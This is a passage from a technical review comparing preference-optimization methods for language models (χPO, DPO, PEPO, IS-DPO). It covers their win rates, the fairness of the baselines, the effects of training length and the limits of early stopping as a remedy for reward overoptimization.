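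Only the setting with two passes and β = 0.05 used the theorem's link function, so the comparison there, which χPO led 56.1% to 50.3%, is the most direct test of the chi-squared penalty.

DPO had no comparable search. If the search used the same kind of evaluation as the final comparison, picking the best of four equally good options whose scores are noisy would raise the expected score by about one standard error, which is one or two points here. That could explain χPO's 0.7-point lead in the first row, but not a 10-point lead, let alone DPO's collapse at β = 0.005.

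### Tests of χPO by developers of rival methods

At least two other groups have tested χPO while introducing their own methods. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same Reddit summarization task for two passes, with several values of β. The same "gold" reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the trained models' summaries, so a mismatch between annotator and judge cannot explain any decline in quality.

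With β = 0.01, χPO was the only earlier method that avoided overoptimization. DPO, DPO with a supervised term and length-regularized DPO all reached their best win rates after only 30–40% of the data, then got worse. These results, from a larger model and researchers with no stake in χPO, support Huang and colleagues' main finding.

Their own method, IS-DPO, did better still. It multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by the product of the two responses' probability ratios, π/π_ref, with a cap to keep any pair from dominating. (The printed formula gives the weight a floor instead of a cap, presumably by mistake.) If training has made both responses e^5 times less likely, the weight is e^(−10) and the pair has almost no further influence. The average weight fell during training, so fewer and fewer pairs affected the updates. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping. With weak regularization,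 the policy settled at a KL divergence of about 30, even though they used no evaluation set to decide when to stop.

χPO looked less good under ordinary conditions. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same model for one pass with β = 0.05, once on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data (HH) and once on UltraFeedback. The HH columns give win rates against the chosen responses, according to a reward model and GPT-4. The last two columns are for the models trained on UltraFeedback.

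| Method | HH, reward model | HH, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO+SFT | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

With GPT-4 as the judge, χPO scored almost 4 points lower than DPO on HH, a gap much larger than the variation between three seeds. It also had the lowest MT-Bench score of the five methods tested. It led on AlpacaEval 2.0, but with 805 prompts, the margin could easily be due to chance.

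Using the same β for both methods may have put χPO at a disadvantage here. A β of 0.05 is normal for DPO, but it constrains χPO much more tightly, perhaps too tightly for it to learn the preferences well in one pass. A smaller β might have closed the gap. Still, a developer who replaces the DPO loss with χPO and keeps the old settings could end up with a worse model.

### PEPO over several passes

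Barla and colleagues tested PEPO on larger models: Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, a Llama-3.1-8B model and Yi-34B. They trained low-rank adapters on UltraFeedback with β = 0.1 for both DPO and PEPO. After each pass through the data, each model answered the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct compared its answers with those from the same model before preference training.

On every model, DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes and then dropped significantly. PEPO's rose and then levelled off if the ensemble had enough members. Two members were enough for the 7B models, and the Llama model needed three. On Zephyr and Mistral, adding more members lowered the win rate. Barla and colleagues attribute this drop, which their theory predicts, to each member getting a smaller share of the data.

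These curves show that PEPO resists the decline, but not why. Each member trains on its own part of the data, so it makes fewer updates per pass. With about 61,000 pairs and a batch size of 64, DPO makes roughly 950 updates per pass, and each member of a three-model ensemble makes about 320. If the number of updates drives the decline, comparing the methods by passes favors PEPO, since each member needs three passes to make as many updates as DPO makes in one. If repetition is the problem, the comparison is fair, because both methods repeat every example equally often. Scoring a single member after each pass would help tell these explanations apart.

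Ordinary averaging might also explain some of the gains. In one comparison, Barla and colleagues got higher win rates by generating whole responses with rejection sampling than by taking the minimum over ensemble members at each token. But their acceptance rule subtracted only 0.1 standard deviations from the average, instead of the 1.4 that the guarantee requires for three members. This is close to a plain average, and averaging several models often improves predictions without any pessimism. An ensemble that used only the average would be a useful baseline.

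Splitting the data makes PEPO quick to train if enough hardware is available. With four members on four GPUs, a training pass on the 8B model took 0.9 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for a single model on one GPU, and the total computation was about the same. PEPO is slower at generation, where DPO was the fastest, but Barla and colleagues considered PEPO's token-by-token version the best compromise between speed and quality. The same trade-off appeared after one, two and three training passes.

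### PEPO against χPO and DPO+SFT

Barla and colleagues also compared PEPO with the two earlier pessimistic methods. The table shows each method's win rate, in percent, against the model before preference training, at that method's best pass.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

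This comparison measures how good each method can be when training stops at the right time, not whether quality falls if training continues. PEPO leads χPO by 5.4 and 4.4 points, about two and a half standard errors each. Those errors cover only variation between prompts, because every result comes from a single random seed. AlpacaEval win rates can vary by several points between seeds, so the lead over χPO is less secure than it looks. The 14.8-point lead over DPO+SFT on Mistral is too large to dismiss as seed variation.

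PEPO had several advantages in this test besides its algorithm. Barla and colleagues tried PEPO with ensembles of two, three and four members but list one configuration for each baseline. For χPO, that was β = 0.1 with γ = 1, although Huang and colleagues had needed to search over link functions to get good performance. For DPO+SFT, the supervised term used both chosen and rejected answers to estimate the data distribution. Liu and colleagues recommend using the chosen answers, and training a model to imitate rejected answers could well lower its win rate.

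The choice of judge also adds uncertainty. Language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, and preference training tends to produce them. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, length-regularized DPO led DPO by 2 points with a reward model as the judge but trailed it by 13 points with GPT-4. An 87% win rate from one model judge may not mean that people would prefer the answers that often.

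Barla and colleagues attributed PEPO's lead to a mismatch between the data and the reference policy, and tested this explanation on a three-action bandit with average rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1. The data contained the best action 93% of the time. When the reference policy matched the data, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO. This is an easy test for χPO, because a reference policy that picks the best action 93% of the time already earns an average of 1.465 out of a possible 1.5, so staying close to it is nearly optimal.

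When the reference policy instead put 99.95% of its probability on one of the worse actions, PEPO still found the best action given enough data, while χPO and DPO failed. χPO's failure follows from the settings. The best action had a reference probability of 0.00025 and β was 0.001, so even if χPO had learned all three average rewards exactly, its penalty would have kept the best action's probability to about 12%. The bandit experiment confirms that a bad enough mismatch makes χPO fail, but it doesn't show that this is why χPO trailed PEPO on language models. Weaker tuning is at least as plausible an explanation for the UltraFeedback results.

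### How far to trust a developer's own comparison

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with 20 versions of DPO, including IPO and conservative DPO, under identical conditions. Each version used preference pairs made from GSM8K maths problems and was run with five seeds. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Li found that no variant was significantly better than ordinary DPO and one was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

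χPO and PEPO were not among the 20. The runs were also fairly short and used settings that suit DPO, so they say nothing about tolerance of long training or a badly chosen β. And the test could detect only large effects. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, and even a variant with a 4.1-point lead did not pass the significance threshold. The study is a reason to doubt small leads, such as χPO's 0.7 points in the standard setup. It doesn't cast doubt on the difference between 51.6% and 0.5%.

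Li's results also show that rankings can change with model size. SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model, was the worst of the main offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. The evidence that χPO resists decline comes from models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Barla and colleagues tested larger models, but their published comparison gives only χPO's best pass. It is therefore still unclear whether χPO's quality holds up in long training at 7 billion parameters or more.

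### Stopping early instead

Since the quality of a DPO model's answers rises before it falls, an alternative to changing the loss is to stop training at the right moment. Validation loss is the usual guide for when to stop, but it is a poor one for DPO. Barla and colleagues plotted DPO's validation loss alongside its win rate and found that the checkpoint with the lowest loss did not give the best answers. Checkpoints with higher loss tended to have higher win rates. Mahadik and colleagues found the same problem when choosing between runs with different settings.

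More validation data would not fix this, because one policy can have a lower DPO loss than another and still have a lower win rate. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) finds such pairs when it plots win rate against DPO loss for many policies in a setting where the preference function is known.

Early stopping is more practical than Barla and colleagues conclude. They rule it out because developers cannot monitor the quality of generated answers during training, but they measured win rates after every pass themselves, with a judge model that anyone can download. For the 8B model, generating and judging a full set of answers with PEPO took about half an hour on their faster GPU, compared with 3.6 hours of training per pass, and a single DPO model generates faster than an ensemble. PEPO still needs such checks, since the right number of ensemble members differed between models and they identified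 it from the win rate.

But checking once per pass may be too infrequent, because DPO peaked after about half a pass in Huang and colleagues' run and even earlier in Nguyen and colleagues' loosely regularized runs. A developer would need to save and judge several checkpoints within the first pass. A judge model can also be consistently biased, and choosing the checkpoint it scores highest would then mildly optimize for that bias.

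Many developers avoid the drop in quality by keeping training short. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), which compares preference datasets, uses one pass of DPO training for seven of its eight models and two passes for the eighth. χPO's advantage over DPO at β = 0.05 is largest at four passes, but training for that long would be unusual in practice.

There is also little evidence that a second pass over the training data helps. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with several DPO baselines, for one and two passes, to check whether its own method won only because it made more updates. The second pass helped some baselines slightly and hurt others. The best baseline win rate, as judged by a reward model, was 61.3% after one pass and 59.5% after two.
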